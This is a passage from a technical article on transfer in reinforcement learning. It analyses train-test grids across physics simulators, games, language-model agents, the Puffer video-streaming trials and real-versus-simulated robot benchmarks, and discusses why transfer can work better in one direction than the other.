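| MuJoCoUni | MotrixSim | 32.0 | 91% | 5.32 cm |

The controller from MotrixSim finished fewer episodes in MuJoCoUni than the native one and followed the motion less accurately, although its return was almost 10 points higher. Episode completion and tracking accuracy are defined the same way for every controller, so they can be compared down a column.

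Which direction of transfer looks worse depends on the measure. The controller from MotrixSim drops 8 percentage points in finished episodes and the one from MuJoCoUni drops 6, but the transfer loss is 5 points into MuJoCoUni and 9 into MotrixSim. With 100 episodes per cell and a single controller per row, these results can't establish which direction is worse.

In the other three tasks, every controller finished every episode in both simulators. For walking and dancing, changing simulators made very little difference on any measure. But in a flip off a wall, the imported controllers had joint errors of about 6 cm, nearly 40% larger than the native controllers' 4.4 cm. The finish rate did not show this loss of accuracy. Jia and colleagues consider these errors small and conclude that the controllers generalise between the simulators. That is reasonable for the eight controllers they tested,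 but controllers trained with other seeds might do worse.

### Same engine, different setting

In *VMimic*, Lu and Chen (2026) also trained the G1 to follow human motions, using 40 recorded clips. Their score is the reward collected over a clip as a share of the maximum, so perfect tracking scores 1 and a robot that falls collects no reward for the rest of the clip. They trained in their own simulator, NablaEngine, and used MuJoCo Warp as an independent test. The two simulators calculate the same MuJoCo dynamics differently, and both used the same robot model and settings.

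After full training, five controllers from separate seeds averaged 0.930 in both simulators. Lu and Chen also tested an earlier version of their method partway through training, with three seeds in each simulator:

| | Tested in NablaEngine | Tested in MuJoCo Warp |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained in NablaEngine** | 0.819 | 0.809 |
| **Trained in MuJoCo Warp** | 0.817 | 0.830 |

In each simulator, the controllers trained there scored about 0.01 higher than those trained in the other. The transfer loss is 0.021 from NablaEngine to MuJoCo Warp and 0.002 in the other direction, but this difference is not good evidence of asymmetry. Retesting the same controller in MuJoCo Warp can change its score by 0.01 to 0.04 if it falls during a clip, and three seeds are too few to average out much of the training noise.

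Self-collisions made a much larger difference. InstantTrack, another program for training the same robot, originally simulated it without them, so the robot's limbs could pass through one another. Controllers trained that way scored 0.87 in that simulation and 0.75 in NablaEngine, where limbs do collide. Lu and Chen changed the settings separately to find the cause. Turning on self-collisions in MuJoCo Warp was enough to lower the score to 0.75. The shapes used for detecting collisions accounted for about 0.02, and the number of steps in the contact calculation had no measurable effect.

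Little of the fall from 0.87 in the training environment to 0.75 with self-collisions seems to come from tracking being harder when limbs can collide. InstantTrack reached 0.890 when Lu and Chen trained it with self-collisions, compared with 0.900 without them. Measured from 0.890, the transfer loss is about 0.14. This figure is approximate because the controllers that fell from 0.87 to 0.75 may come from a different version of the program.

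So two environments called "MuJoCo Warp" in a grid labelled only by engine could differ more than MuJoCo Warp and NablaEngine do. Changing one setting at a time, as Lu and Chen did, could also help explain the 2020 ant results. If the ant controllers from Bullet ran in MuJoCo with the 84 force readings set to zero, any improvement would show how much of their failure came from the padding.

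## Why transfer works better in one direction than the other

Zero padding in the observations is one of several things that can make transfer easier in one direction, and the scores alone rarely show which one is responsible. Each cause below tends to produce its own pattern in the grid, and each has an experiment that would help confirm or exclude it. Many of these experiments reuse existing controllers, so they need no new training. Several causes can act at once, so finding one does not exclude the others.

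### Unequal difficulty

An environment's difficulty cancels out of the transfer loss if it affects every controller equally. But difficulty can also change how much the choice of controller matters, which makes the transfer loss larger in one direction than the other.

Two cart-poles can have identical physics and start states but different tracks, one extending 2.4 units either side of the centre and the other only 1 unit. A controller trained on the wide track can drift 2 units from the centre without losing any reward, but the same drift ends the episode on the narrow track. Any run that stays on the narrow track would also stay on the wide one, so controllers trained on the narrow track score at least as well on the wide track as on the narrow one.

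Nearly every controller, often including the reference controller, scores well in the easier environment's column of the grid, while scores in the harder environment's column are spread out. If an environment is too hard for any controller, scores in its column are uniformly low, so small transfer losses there are little evidence of successful transfer.

To test whether the strictness of the task causes the asymmetry, an engineer can change the task's difficulty without changing the physics, then rerun the same controllers. For instance, the engineer could widen the narrow track, or score a robot on staying upright instead of on walking 20 metres. If the asymmetry disappears, the strictness of the task was responsible.

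### A stability margin that is wider on one side

In the earlier motor example, a controller could cope with a much weaker motor than the one it trained on, but not with one twice as strong. Delay can have a similar one-sided effect. Suppose b = 1 and each push takes effect one step late:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t−1)

If the controller applies u = −kx with gain k, substituting x(t) = zᵗ into the system with the delay gives z² − 1.2z + k = 0. The error shrinks only if both values of z are smaller than 1 in size, which requires k to be between 0.2 and 1. Without the delay, any k between 0.2 and 2.2 works. Every gain that works with the delay therefore also works without it, but the best gain without the delay, 1.2, makes the error grow when the delay is present.

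If the rows and columns are ordered by motor strength or delay, the failures from this cause lie on one side of the diagonal and begin suddenly at a threshold. Recordings of the failed episodes show growing side-to-side swings. Cho and colleagues assume that a controller's drop from home is θ|x − x′|, with the same slope θ in both directions, so their model can't reproduce this pattern. Fitting separate slopes for increases and decreases would be a simple improvement, although a straight line would still miss the threshold.

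An engineer can test for overshoot by multiplying the imported controller's actions by a constant. The controller with gain 2.4 diverges on the b = 2 motor, but dividing its commands by four gives a gain of 0.6, the best possible for that motor. A recovery like this suggests that overshoot caused the failure. The engineer can also measure the controller's margin without a second environment, by scaling its actions up and down in the training environment, or adding delay, until it fails.

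### A native controller that learned badly

Controllers transferred into an environment look good when the controllers trained there are poor, as happened with DDPG on the inverted pendulum. The poorly trained controllers will often do badly in the other environment too, which increases the loss when they are transferred.

A negative transfer loss is the clearest sign that training in an environment has failed to find the best controller, if the loss is larger than chance would explain. It means that controllers trained elsewhere score higher in that environment than controllers trained there. The best controller for an environment would score at least as high there as any other controller with the same inputs and the same kind of network.

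Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) found many such cases in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, named for the idea that a tennis player might prepare better for a windy outdoor match by practising indoors. They wrote 60 variants of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout on small grids, with different layouts, opponents and levels of noise. The noise made small random changes to the transition probabilities, so that a move occasionally led to a state that the normal rules do not allow. For each condition they trained 500 controllers for 1,000 episodes each, using simple methods that store a value for each combination of state and action in a table.

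In several variants, controllers trained without noise scored higher in the noisy game than controllers trained in that noisy game. A rule change gave a similar result: in a version of Pac-Man where ghosts could teleport, controllers trained against randomly moving ghosts beat those trained in that version. The differences were statistically clear (p < 0.001), but with 500 controllers per condition even a small difference would be, so the low p-value doesn't show that an engineer would gain much. Each comparison also covers only one test environment, or one column of the matrix. Measuring the asymmetry would require testing the noise-trained controllers in the clean game too.

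Noise may have made the values in the table harder to learn. The published learning rate stayed at 0.05 throughout, so each surprising outcome kept moving the estimates. An experimenter could test this explanation by continuing to train the controllers trained without noise in the noisy game. If their scores fell towards those of the native controllers, learning under noise would be the cause. If their scores held or rose, the native controllers' lower scores probably came from a poor start.

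More direct evidence comes from simulated robots. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) tested controllers on a cart-pole with several kinds of noise. According to Bordne and Biedenkapp's *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), controllers in that study scored lower when trained with observation noise than without it, at every noise level used in testing.

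Bordne and Biedenkapp suspected that networks trained on noisy data lose some of their ability to learn from later experience. They trained SAC controllers for a million steps on three simulated robots, with five seeds per setting, and in some runs they reset the networks to random weights every 200,000 steps. Resets improved the final scores on the two harder tasks, a running four-legged robot and a walking humanoid, and their relative advantage grew with the observation noise. A reset changes only the learning process, so the points it recovers were not lost to a harder task. Resets did not recover all the lost performance, however, and on the humanoid every variant ended up at about the same level when the noise reached 0.05. Bordne and Biedenkapp also found that the main problem in the hardest settings was that the method's estimates of future reward grew out of control.

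### Different states visited in training

A robot that trains on a slippery floor often slips, so it practises recovering from awkward postures that a robot trained on a dry floor rarely encounters. When the two swap floors, the robot trained on the slippery floor has already seen most of the states it will encounter, while the robot trained on the dry floor has to act in states that its training didn't cover.

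Bono and colleagues attribute their results partly to differences in which state-action pairs the controllers had explored. For each pair of controllers, they measured the share of state-action pairs that only one of the two had explored. On average, this share was higher in the games where the native controller won (p < 0.05 for Pac-Man). When both controllers had explored mostly the same state-action pairs, the one trained without noise did as well or better.

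Similar exploration could explain why the imported controller matches the native one, but not why it outperforms it, which still seems to require something like poor native training. The measure also combines the pairs explored only by one controller with those explored only by the other, so it gives the same value for transfer in either direction. The share of pairs that only the native controller explored might better predict the imported controller's failures.

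Taken literally, the published correlations also contradict Bono and colleagues' account. They define the reward gap as the imported controller's score minus the native one's, and report that it correlates with the difference in exploration at +0.43 for Pac-Man and +0.26 for Pong. This would mean that imported controllers did relatively better when exploration differed more. Bono and colleagues may have reversed the sign of the gap somewhere, but until that is clear, the comparison of group averages is the better evidence.

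The games are also small enough for a program to list every state. A robot with continuous joint angles almost never returns to exactly the same state, so measuring overlap would require a rule for deciding which states are similar enough to count as the same. Bono and colleagues leave open how far the effect extends to real environments and deep reinforcement learning, although a supplementary test on Pac-Man with DQN, using 50 controllers per condition, gave consistent results.

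If missing states are the cause, the grid should show good transfer from the environment with more varied states to the one with fewer. Other causes can produce the same pattern, so recordings are more useful. They should show the imported controller doing well until it enters an unfamiliar state. A quick test is to start the dry-floor robot on the dry floor in the postures recorded on the slippery one. If it falls, it never learned to handle those postures. A stronger test is to retrain it on the dry floor with random pushes, which adds the missing states without changing the friction. If it can then walk on the slippery floor, missing states were the main cause.

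### Reliance on a signal that only one environment supplies

A controller may learn to use information that another environment doesn't provide. For example, a robot arm trained with a coloured marker beside each object may rely on the marker and fail when it is missing, while an arm trained without markers can usually ignore them if they appear. In the train-test matrix, controllers trained with such a signal do well only in the columns for environments that have it, while those trained without it do about equally well in all columns. Removing the signal from the training environment, and then retraining without it, tests whether the signal explains the difference.

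Recent studies have run similar experiments on language-model agents, which choose actions by writing text, but these are only an analogy for physical controllers because the agents already have a great deal of knowledge from earlier training. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in each of five text environments and tested them in all five. Training the larger model in BabyAI, a simulated grid world, lowered its score in WebShop, an online-shopping simulation, from 28.59 to 10.25. Training it in WebShop raised its BabyAI score from 67.00 to 79.21.

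Xi and colleagues think the fall happened because the model came to depend on a list of valid actions, which only BabyAI, of the five environments, supplies at every turn. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.30 to 28.36 and the 7B model's scores in two other environments, and none of these environments has a list.

A follow-up experiment trained one version of the 3B model in BabyAI with the list and another with only a few fixed examples of actions. Both versions improved in BabyAI, from 27.3% success to about 32%. In ALFWorld, a household simulation, both succeeded in about one of 80 games, the same as before training, and supplying a list there did not help. Removing the list in BabyAI lowered the success of the version trained with it to 27.3%, a smaller drop than the untrained model's, from 27.3% to 18.8%. These results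 are evidence against a strong dependence on the list. However, the follow-up used one training run per version and did not repeat the case that needed explaining, the 7B model in WebShop. Success in ALFWorld was also too low to show any further decline.

*LatentGym* provides a complete two-by-two grid for a different signal. Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026), in *LatentGym*, trained a model on sequences of ten related games, such as guessing hidden numbers that keep coming from the same small set. In one condition, the model saw the correct answer after each game. In the other, it saw only the result. The scores are totals over the ten games, with a maximum of about 10:

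| | Tested with answers | Tested without answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained with answers** | 8.940 | 8.431 |
| **Trained without answers** | 9.044 | 8.895 |

The transfer loss is 0.46 for models that lose access to the answers and −0.10 for models that gain it. This asymmetry is only suggestive, because each row averages six training runs and the difference between the two losses could have a standard error as large as 0.3. The models trained without answers also did better in both columns, possibly because training with answers worked less well. Adding the two losses cancels any such overall advantage, and the positive sum, 0.36, is consistent with some reliance on the answers.

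Adding irrelevant signals during training may also help to stop a controller relying on particular signals. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding unrelated text, such as the colour of a wall, to the observations in half of the training episodes. Across six comparisons, combined success in the other environments rose by 6% to 33%, calculated from the published success rates, although results in some individual cells got worse.

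### Training on a broader range

Transfer should be asymmetric when one controller is trained on a range of environments and another on a single environment within it. The first has trained in conditions like those of the single environment, while the second has trained in only a small part of the range. The congestion controllers trained for 1 to 100 senders and for one or two senders showed this asymmetry. In the matrix, the row for a broadly trained controller shows reasonably good scores in many columns, though often slightly below those of the controller trained for that column's environment. The row for a narrowly trained controller shows good scores only in environments similar to its own.

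The grid doesn't show whether the benefit comes from variety or from having trained on the test conditions. To find out, an experimenter can do the same amount of training on an equally wide range that leaves out the test environment.

In the motor example, two equally wide training ranges give different results on the b = 2 motor. The earlier compromise gain of 0.96, for motors from b = 0.5 to 2, works. The range from 0.25 to 1 is also fourfold, but its best compromise gain is 1.92, which multiplies the error on the b = 2 motor by 1.2 − 3.84 = −2.64 at every step, so the error grows. The variety in the second range doesn't help because it includes only weaker motors. It could help a neural network with memory, which might do better if varied training had taught it to estimate the motor's strength from the first few steps.

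### Is the harder environment the better one to train in?

This is a common interpretation of an asymmetric grid, and the narrow track and the delayed controller both support it. It holds only if controllers that succeed in the harder environment also succeed in the easier one, and if training in the harder environment still works.

Both conditions seem to hold in *An Optical Control Environment for Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2022), where controllers adjust a simulated laser system to produce high-energy pulses. The simulation has easy, medium and hard modes, with more noise in the harder ones. Controllers trained in hard mode did well in all three modes, while those trained in easier modes did worse when moved to harder ones. The hard-mode controllers' success in the easier modes is more informative than this drop, which is weak evidence by itself because noise probably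 also lowers the scores of controllers trained in the harder modes.

The first condition fails when what a controller learns in the harder environment doesn't work in the easier one. A cart with a very weak motor may be harder to control than one with a strong motor, but the large commands the weak motor needs would make the strong one overshoot. Transfer can also be asymmetric between equally difficult environments, as in the earlier example, where all three motors are equally easy for their native controllers.

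The Indoor-Training Effect is a counterexample to the second condition. Another comes from *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), in which one program designs training mazes for a controller. If the program is rewarded only for making the controller fail, it can produce mazes that no controller could solve, which teach the controller nothing. Controllers trained this way did significantly worse than the others in a new maze with 50 blocks, a test that was meant to be easy. The paper's method, PAIRED, instead rewards the program for the difference between two controllers' scores, which favours mazes that at least one of them can solve. Controllers trained with PAIRED solved two long, unfamiliar mazes in 40% and 18% of trials, and the method's advantage over the others grew as the tests got harder.

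Whether a task is too hard to learn from also depends on the learner. Xi and colleagues divided the tasks within each of their five environments into easy and hard ones. Training on the hard tasks gave the better overall score in four environments for the 7B model, but in only two for the 3B model. In TextCraft, a crafting game, the 3B model solved 42.2% of the hard tasks after training on hard tasks and 49.4% after training on easy ones. It had solved only 2.3% of the hard tasks before training, so it may have had too few successes to learn from. The 7B model started at 16.0% and reached 57.3% after training on hard tasks, compared with 47.4% after training on easy ones. These scores average eight attempts per task, which does not reduce the variation from one training run to another.

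Results across different environments are less consistent. In one of the grids that Liu and colleagues published, all 12 off-diagonal scores were below those of the starting model. Training in Sokoban and SciWorld, the two environments with the lowest success rates before training, reduced performance elsewhere the least. But training in WebShop, the easiest environment, reduced it less than training in ALFWorld.

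The amount and kind of difficulty also matter. In *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026), language-model agents trained with ambiguous instructions and faulty tool results improved even on tests without noise, the opposite of the Indoor-Training Effect. But when the researchers removed their control over how noise entered training, the agents did worse on all four reported scores than agents trained without noise. Before preferring the harder environment, an engineer should check that its native controllers clearly beat the reference there and keep that advantage in the easier environment.

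| Cause | Pattern in the grid | Test |
|---|---|---|
| **Unequal difficulty** | Nearly all controllers do well in one column, while scores in the other are spread out. | Relax the harder task's pass condition and rerun the same controllers. |
| **One-sided stability margin** | With environments in order, failures lie on one side of the diagonal and start suddenly. | Scale the imported controller's actions, or add delay at home. |
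| **Native controller learned badly** | Imported controllers match or beat the native one. | Try another training method, or continue training the imported controller in the test environment. |
| **Different states visited** | Transfer works from the environment with more varied states to the one with fewer. | Start the controller at home in the unfamiliar states, then retrain with them included. |
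| **Reliance on a signal** | Controllers trained with the signal fail where it is missing. Those trained without it do well in both columns. | Remove the signal at home, then retrain without it. |
| **Broader training range** | One row does fairly well in many columns, while a narrow row does well only near home. | Train on an equally wide range that leaves out the test environment. |

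## Grids that include the real world

Many of the tests for explaining an asymmetry need a complete grid, and grids with a real system in them are seldom complete. The smallest has one simulator and one real system:

| | Tested in simulation | Tested in reality |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained in simulation** | J(sim, sim) | J(sim, real) |
| **Trained in reality** | J(real, sim) | J(real, real) |

Which cells are missing usually depends on how the controllers learn. Most studies that use reinforcement learning fill only the top row, to avoid training on a physical robot. Without J(real, real), a low score on the robot could mean that training in simulation reduced performance, or just that the real task is hard for any controller.

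Few of these studies fill J(real, sim) either, although it is a good test of the simulator. If a controller works on the real robot but fails in simulation, the simulator must be inaccurate in some way that matters to that controller. Without this cell, readers also cannot calculate the transfer loss from reality to simulation or compare it with the loss from simulation to reality.

In imitation learning, the recordings often come from real robots, so developers often fill in the bottom row first. A developer with only that row can't tell whether simulated training would have been good enough. If a study reports J(sim, real) without J(sim, sim), a low score could mean that the controller never learned the task.

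### A randomised trial on live television

Video streaming is one of the few fields where researchers have filled the real column on a large scale. A streaming service cuts each programme into short chunks and stores every chunk at several levels of compression. A controller decides which version of the next chunk to send. Larger versions look better but take longer to arrive. The viewer's device keeps a buffer of video that has arrived but not yet played, and the picture stalls when the buffer runs out.

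In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) tested five controllers on Puffer, a public website they built to stream live television in the United States. Puffer randomly assigned each visit to a controller, and viewers did not know which one they had. The researchers analysed 637,189 streams, or 13.1 years of video, from the main trial, which covered about eight months of 2019.

The simplest controller, BBA, chooses chunks based only on how full the buffer is. It raises the limit on chunk size as the buffer fills, and Puffer's version sends the best-looking chunk within that limit. MPC-HM estimates the connection's speed from the last five chunks and plans several chunks ahead, and RobustMPC-HM is a more cautious variant. Pensieve is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. Fugu uses the same kind of planner as MPC-HM, but a neural network trained on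 Puffer's data predicts how long each chunk will take to arrive.

| Controller | Time stalled | Picture quality | Variation in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fugu** | 0.13% | 16.64 dB | 0.74 dB |
| **MPC-HM** | 0.22% | 16.61 dB | 0.79 dB |
| **BBA** | 0.19% | 16.56 dB | 1.11 dB |
| **Pensieve** | 0.17% | 16.26 dB | 1.05 dB |
| **RobustMPC-HM** | 0.12% | 16.01 dB | 0.98 dB |

(Picture quality is SSIM, a measure of how closely the compressed picture matches the original. Higher is better for quality, and lower is better in the other two columns.)

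Over ten hours of viewing, these figures mean about 47 seconds of stalling with Fugu and 68 with BBA. Only Fugu beat BBA on both stalling and picture quality. RobustMPC-HM stalled least but had the worst picture, while MPC-HM had a slightly better picture than BBA but stalled more. BBA did surprisingly well for an older rule that researchers mostly used as a baseline.

The differences in stalling are also hard to measure. Only 4% of streams stalled, so a few bad connections can greatly change a controller's average. Even with at least 2.5 years of video per controller, the 95% confidence intervals on stalling ran from ±13% to ±21% of the measured value. Pensieve's advantage over BBA, 0.17% against 0.19%, is well within this margin. Yan and colleagues point out that earlier papers claimed improvements of similar size based on recorded network speeds or real tests lasting hours or days.

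Pensieve's place in the table reflects its design as well as how well it transferred. It was designed to maximise bitrate rather than SSIM, and unlike the other four it didn't receive the SSIM of upcoming chunks. A version designed to maximise SSIM might have done better.

### The same method trained in emulation and on real data

Fugu gives a cleaner comparison because Yan and colleagues trained two versions of it, the second in an emulator that ran the real streaming software over an artificial connection. The emulator varied the connection's speed to match recordings of American home broadband and added a fixed delay of 40 milliseconds. From late January to early April 2019, Puffer randomly assigned viewers to both versions of Fugu and to the other controllers.

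The emulation-trained version performed far worse than the one trained on Puffer's data, and worse than every other controller in the trial. Both versions used the same planning method, so the training data is the most likely cause. Because one version was trained on Puffer's own data, the difference between them is also a true transfer loss, which is rarely measured on a real system. But the published emulation results have only one entry for Fugu and don't compare the two versions in emulation, so part of the loss could come from poor training in the emulator.

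Testing controllers in the emulator was also misleading. In emulation, Pensieve stalled least, MPC-HM had the best picture quality, and nearly all the controllers struck a reasonable compromise between stalling and quality. On Puffer, BBA matched or beat both Pensieve and MPC-HM overall.

Training on more realistic network speeds was not enough to fix this. Yan and colleagues retrained Pensieve in simulation on speeds recorded from Puffer viewers and ran it live for a month in early 2020. It did better than the original Pensieve but still significantly worse than BBA and Fugu. One likely reason is that a recording of speeds omits other network conditions, such as changes in delay and competing traffic. The measured speed also depends on the size of the chunk sent, so a simulator that replays the recording can mispredict the result when the controller chooses a different size.

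Real data was not enough by itself either. When Yan and colleagues replaced Fugu's neural network with a linear model trained in the same way, the system spent 2.5 times as much time stalled. When they made the network predict a single arrival time instead of a probability for each possible time, stalling was five times worse.

Yan and colleagues also compared versions of Fugu trained in February, March, April and May 2019 with one retrained every day. This makes a matrix with five rows and one column, where the context is the date of the training data. The older versions did as well as the retrained one, up to 11 months after training. The researchers had expected daily retraining to help and called the result a disappointment, but it suggests that operators of such a system could retrain it less often.

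### A reply from simulation

In *Practically High Performant Neural Adaptive Video Streaming*, Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attributed the poor results of simulation-trained reinforcement learning in the Puffer trial to the mix of training examples, rather than to the method itself. In their Puffer recordings, under 6.5% of streams had an average speed below what the highest-quality video needs. In the 2019 trial, slow connections made up 14% of viewing time but 83% of the stalls. A controller trained on randomly chosen recordings therefore spends most of its training on connections where almost any choice works.

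Their method, Plume, sorts the recordings into groups with similar features, such as average speed and how much the speed varies. Its simpler form then weights each group by one divided by its share of the data. If 95% of recordings are fast and 5% are slow, the weights are about 1.05 and 20, so each group supplies half of the training.

Gelato is a new controller trained with Plume, by reinforcement learning in a simulator that replayed Puffer recordings from spring 2021. It then ran on Puffer from October 2022 to October 2023, in a comparison that covered 58.9 years of video across all the controllers. Gelato spent 78% less time stalled than Fugu and 81% less than BBA, and its picture quality was better by 0.12 and 0.15 dB respectively. This is strong evidence that a controller trained in simulation can work on the real system, at least when the simulator replays that system's own data.

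Only part of this was due to Plume. A version of Gelato trained on randomly chosen recordings stalled 45% less than CausalSim, a hand-written rule tuned by simulation, while the version trained with Plume stalled 75% less. Plume therefore cut stalling from 55% of CausalSim's level to 25%, a reduction of a little over half. Even without Plume, Gelato did well where the retrained Pensieve had not. Gelato had a different network, more information about the stream and a reward based on SSIM, and the live trial doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

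Two details of the comparison favour Gelato. Patel and colleagues trained four controllers with different seeds and put the best one on Puffer, so its results are better than a typical training run would give. The version of Fugu in the comparison dated from February 2019. Its age had made no difference after 11 months, but it was more than four years old by the end of this trial. Neither detail seems likely to explain a 78% reduction.

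### The same controllers outside Puffer

Puffer is a single real environment, with one server at Stanford and an audience in one country. Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Wild*, tested Puffer's controllers elsewhere with a system called ABR-Arena. They put servers in Zurich, Ohio, São Paulo and Mumbai and paid people to watch through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The controllers included BBA, the February 2019 version of Fugu, and both versions of Gelato, known on Puffer as Maguro (trained with Plume) and Unagi (trained on randomly chosen recordings).

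On Puffer, in data from March 2025, both versions of Gelato (Maguro and Unagi) beat Fugu, and BBA came last. In ABR-Arena, the order for stalling was nearly reversed. Maguro's stall ratio was 277% higher than Fugu's, and Unagi's was 265% higher. BBA did about as well as Fugu on stalling, though its picture quality was worse. In São Paulo, the hardest of the four locations, both versions of Gelato spent more than 3% of the time stalled.

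Fugu was much less sensitive to the move, though its stall ratio was still 86% higher in São Paulo than in Ohio. Hoffman and colleagues attribute this lower sensitivity to Fugu's hybrid design, in which the neural network only predicts arrival times and a conventional planner makes the decisions. That is plausible, but the test compared one hybrid controller with two versions of Gelato, so it can't separate the effect of the design from the other differences between them.

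The test was also small, with 510 hours of video from 11,156 viewers and only 20 of those hours in Mumbai. By Puffer's standards this is far too little to detect a difference of 20%, but the gaps here are much larger. A more serious problem is that session length changed along with location. Sessions averaged 2 minutes 45 seconds, while visits in the 2019 Puffer trial averaged about half an hour. A stream starts with an empty buffer, so short sessions give more weight to the opening seconds, when stalls may be more likely. This could explain some of Gelato's trouble, and running half-hour sessions from the same four servers would show how much.

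Even the Puffer column has changed over time. Fugu's February 2019 version stalled about 50% less in February 2025 than it had six years earlier, although nobody had retrained it. Hoffman and colleagues suspect that viewers with poor connections stopped using the site. Home broadband may also have got faster. Scores from 2019 and 2025 therefore don't belong in the same column, and a fair comparison needs controllers that run side by side, as they did in the original trial.

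### Measuring how well a simulated column predicts a real one

If real tests are this slow, it would help to know when a simulated test can replace them. For this, an engineer needs several controllers with scores in both places. Let Rᵢ be the real score of controller i, Sᵢ its simulated score, and R̄ and S̄ the averages over all N controllers. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²]

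It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no linear relationship and −1 when they lie on a falling line. The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, looks only at mistakes in the ranking:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × vᵢⱼ

Here vᵢⱼ is 1 if simulation puts controllers i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each controller, the formula takes the largest difference in real score between it and any controller it is wrongly ordered with, then averages these differences over all controllers. The result is 0 if simulation ranks the controllers perfectly.

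Take three controllers with these invented scores:

| Controller | Real score | Simulated score |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| **B** | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| **C** | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The average real score is 0.567 and the average simulated score is 0.383. The numerator of r is 0.108 and the denominator is 0.124, so r = 0.87. Simulation ranks only one pair in the wrong order, A and B, whose real scores differ by 0.20. The violation is therefore 0.20 for A, 0.20 for B and 0 for C, so the MMRV is 0.40/3 = 0.13.

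An engineer who picked the controller with the best simulated score would install B and lose 0.20, even though both numbers look respectable. Most of the correlation comes from C, which performs badly in both simulation and reality. If C is removed, r falls from 0.87 to −1. A set of controllers that includes some very weak ones will often give a high correlation even if the simulator can't tell the good ones apart, which is usually what the engineer wants it to do.

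A high r also doesn't mean that the simulated scores are close to the real ones. If every simulated score were half the real one, r would be 1 and the MMRV would be 0. Such a simulator could be used to choose between controllers, but not to decide whether any of them is safe enough to install.

### Robot simulators that rank real-trained controllers

Recent robot studies report much higher correlations than the Puffer results might suggest. Three of them use the DROID set-up, a standard robot arm with a camera on its wrist and others fixed nearby. DROID is also the name of a large collection of real recordings made with this set-up. The studies compare their simulated scores with those from RoboArena, a benchmark in which several institutions test controllers on their own DROID robots.

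*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds a simulated copy of a real scene from a few minutes of video. A reconstruction program turns the video into a 3D scene that looks realistic from any angle, and a physics engine simulates movement and contact. Creating a new scene takes under 20 minutes of human work.

Four controllers, π0, π0-FAST, π0.5 and PaliGemma-binning, each made 20 real attempts and 50 simulated ones in each of six scenes. All four take camera images and a written instruction as input and were trained on real-robot data. The correlation between real and simulated results averaged 0.9 over the six scenes, with a low of 0.81. The simulated results had a correlation of 0.98 with RoboArena's scores.

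To get these figures, Jain and colleagues first gave every controller a little extra training on about 350 simulated demonstrations, none of them from the test scenes or tasks. Without this, the simulated scores didn't rank the controllers accurately. A test that combined a real robot's movements with simulated images suggested that most of the problem came from visual differences, such as missing shadows between objects. Because the controllers had already been trained on images from the simulator, though not of the test scenes, the simulated cells are not quite J(real, sim).

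Jain and colleagues' comparison with LIBERO, a popular hand-built simulation benchmark, shows how home scores can mislead. Following common practice, they trained the four controllers further on LIBERO's tasks and then tested them on those tasks. Nearly all the scores fell between 90% and 95%, while the same controllers ranged from poor to good on the real robot. The further training had made LIBERO a training environment for all four, so the scores were close to J(sim, sim).

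Four controllers are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. For r = 0.9, the usual approximate 95% interval with four points runs from −0.45 to 0.998. Consistent results across six scenes are more convincing than a result from one, but all six scenes use the same four controllers, and nobody knows how well a fifth would fit the pattern. The scores are also noisy, since 20 real attempts leave a wide interval.

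Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) built more than 230,000 indoor scenes for *MolmoSpaces* instead of copying particular rooms. They tested π0, π0-FAST and π0.5, which learned mainly from real data, and the CAP controllers, which each handle one task. None had extra training for the benchmark. For picking up objects, the correlation between simulated scores and real scores from 752 RoboArena tasks was 0.96. For opening and closing things like drawers, the correlation was positive but much less certain, because there were fewer real attempts.

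The 752 tasks make each real score more precise, but each controller still contributes only one point to the correlation. The two scores also measure slightly different things, because RoboArena gives partial credit for unfinished attempts, whereas the simulated score counts only successes, and lifting an object by one centimetre is enough to pass.

The ranking can also depend on details of the test. Kim and colleagues varied the wording of the instruction to pick up an object. With phrases common in the DROID recordings, π0 came within one percentage point of π0.5's success rate, but with other phrases the gap was 14 points. A simulated column that uses only one wording could make the two look equal or make one look clearly better, and either result would be correct for the wording used.

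The third simulator is a video model rather than a physics engine. Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, trained it on the DROID recordings to predict what the cameras will show after each action. The controller acts on the predicted image, the model predicts the next one, and so on for 30 seconds. A vision-language model (GPT-4o by default) then scores the video from 0 to 5. The score counts progress made before any obvious fault in the video, such as an object vanishing, so that the controller isn't penalised for the simulator's mistake.

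They ran eight openly released controllers from RoboArena's leaderboard in simulation, including π0.5 and others built to run on real DROID robots. Each run started from the first images of a real RoboArena attempt. Across 4,186 simulated attempts, the results had a correlation of 0.989 with the leaderboard. With eight controllers, the approximate interval is 0.94 to 0.998, which is much stronger evidence than four controllers can give. The test took 100 hours on one H100 graphics processor or the equivalent.

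Jain and colleagues had less success with an earlier video model, Ctrl-World. Its MMRV was 0.22, and they found that it often generated false outcomes when the robot touched something. The better video and more forgiving scoring used by Jeon and colleagues probably explain part of the difference. Jeon and colleagues also compared averages over many different tasks, where mistakes about individual scenes can cancel out, and their correlation rose as they added more attempts. Their correlation of 0.989 is good evidence about the overall ranking but weaker evidence about which controller would do best in a particular kitchen.

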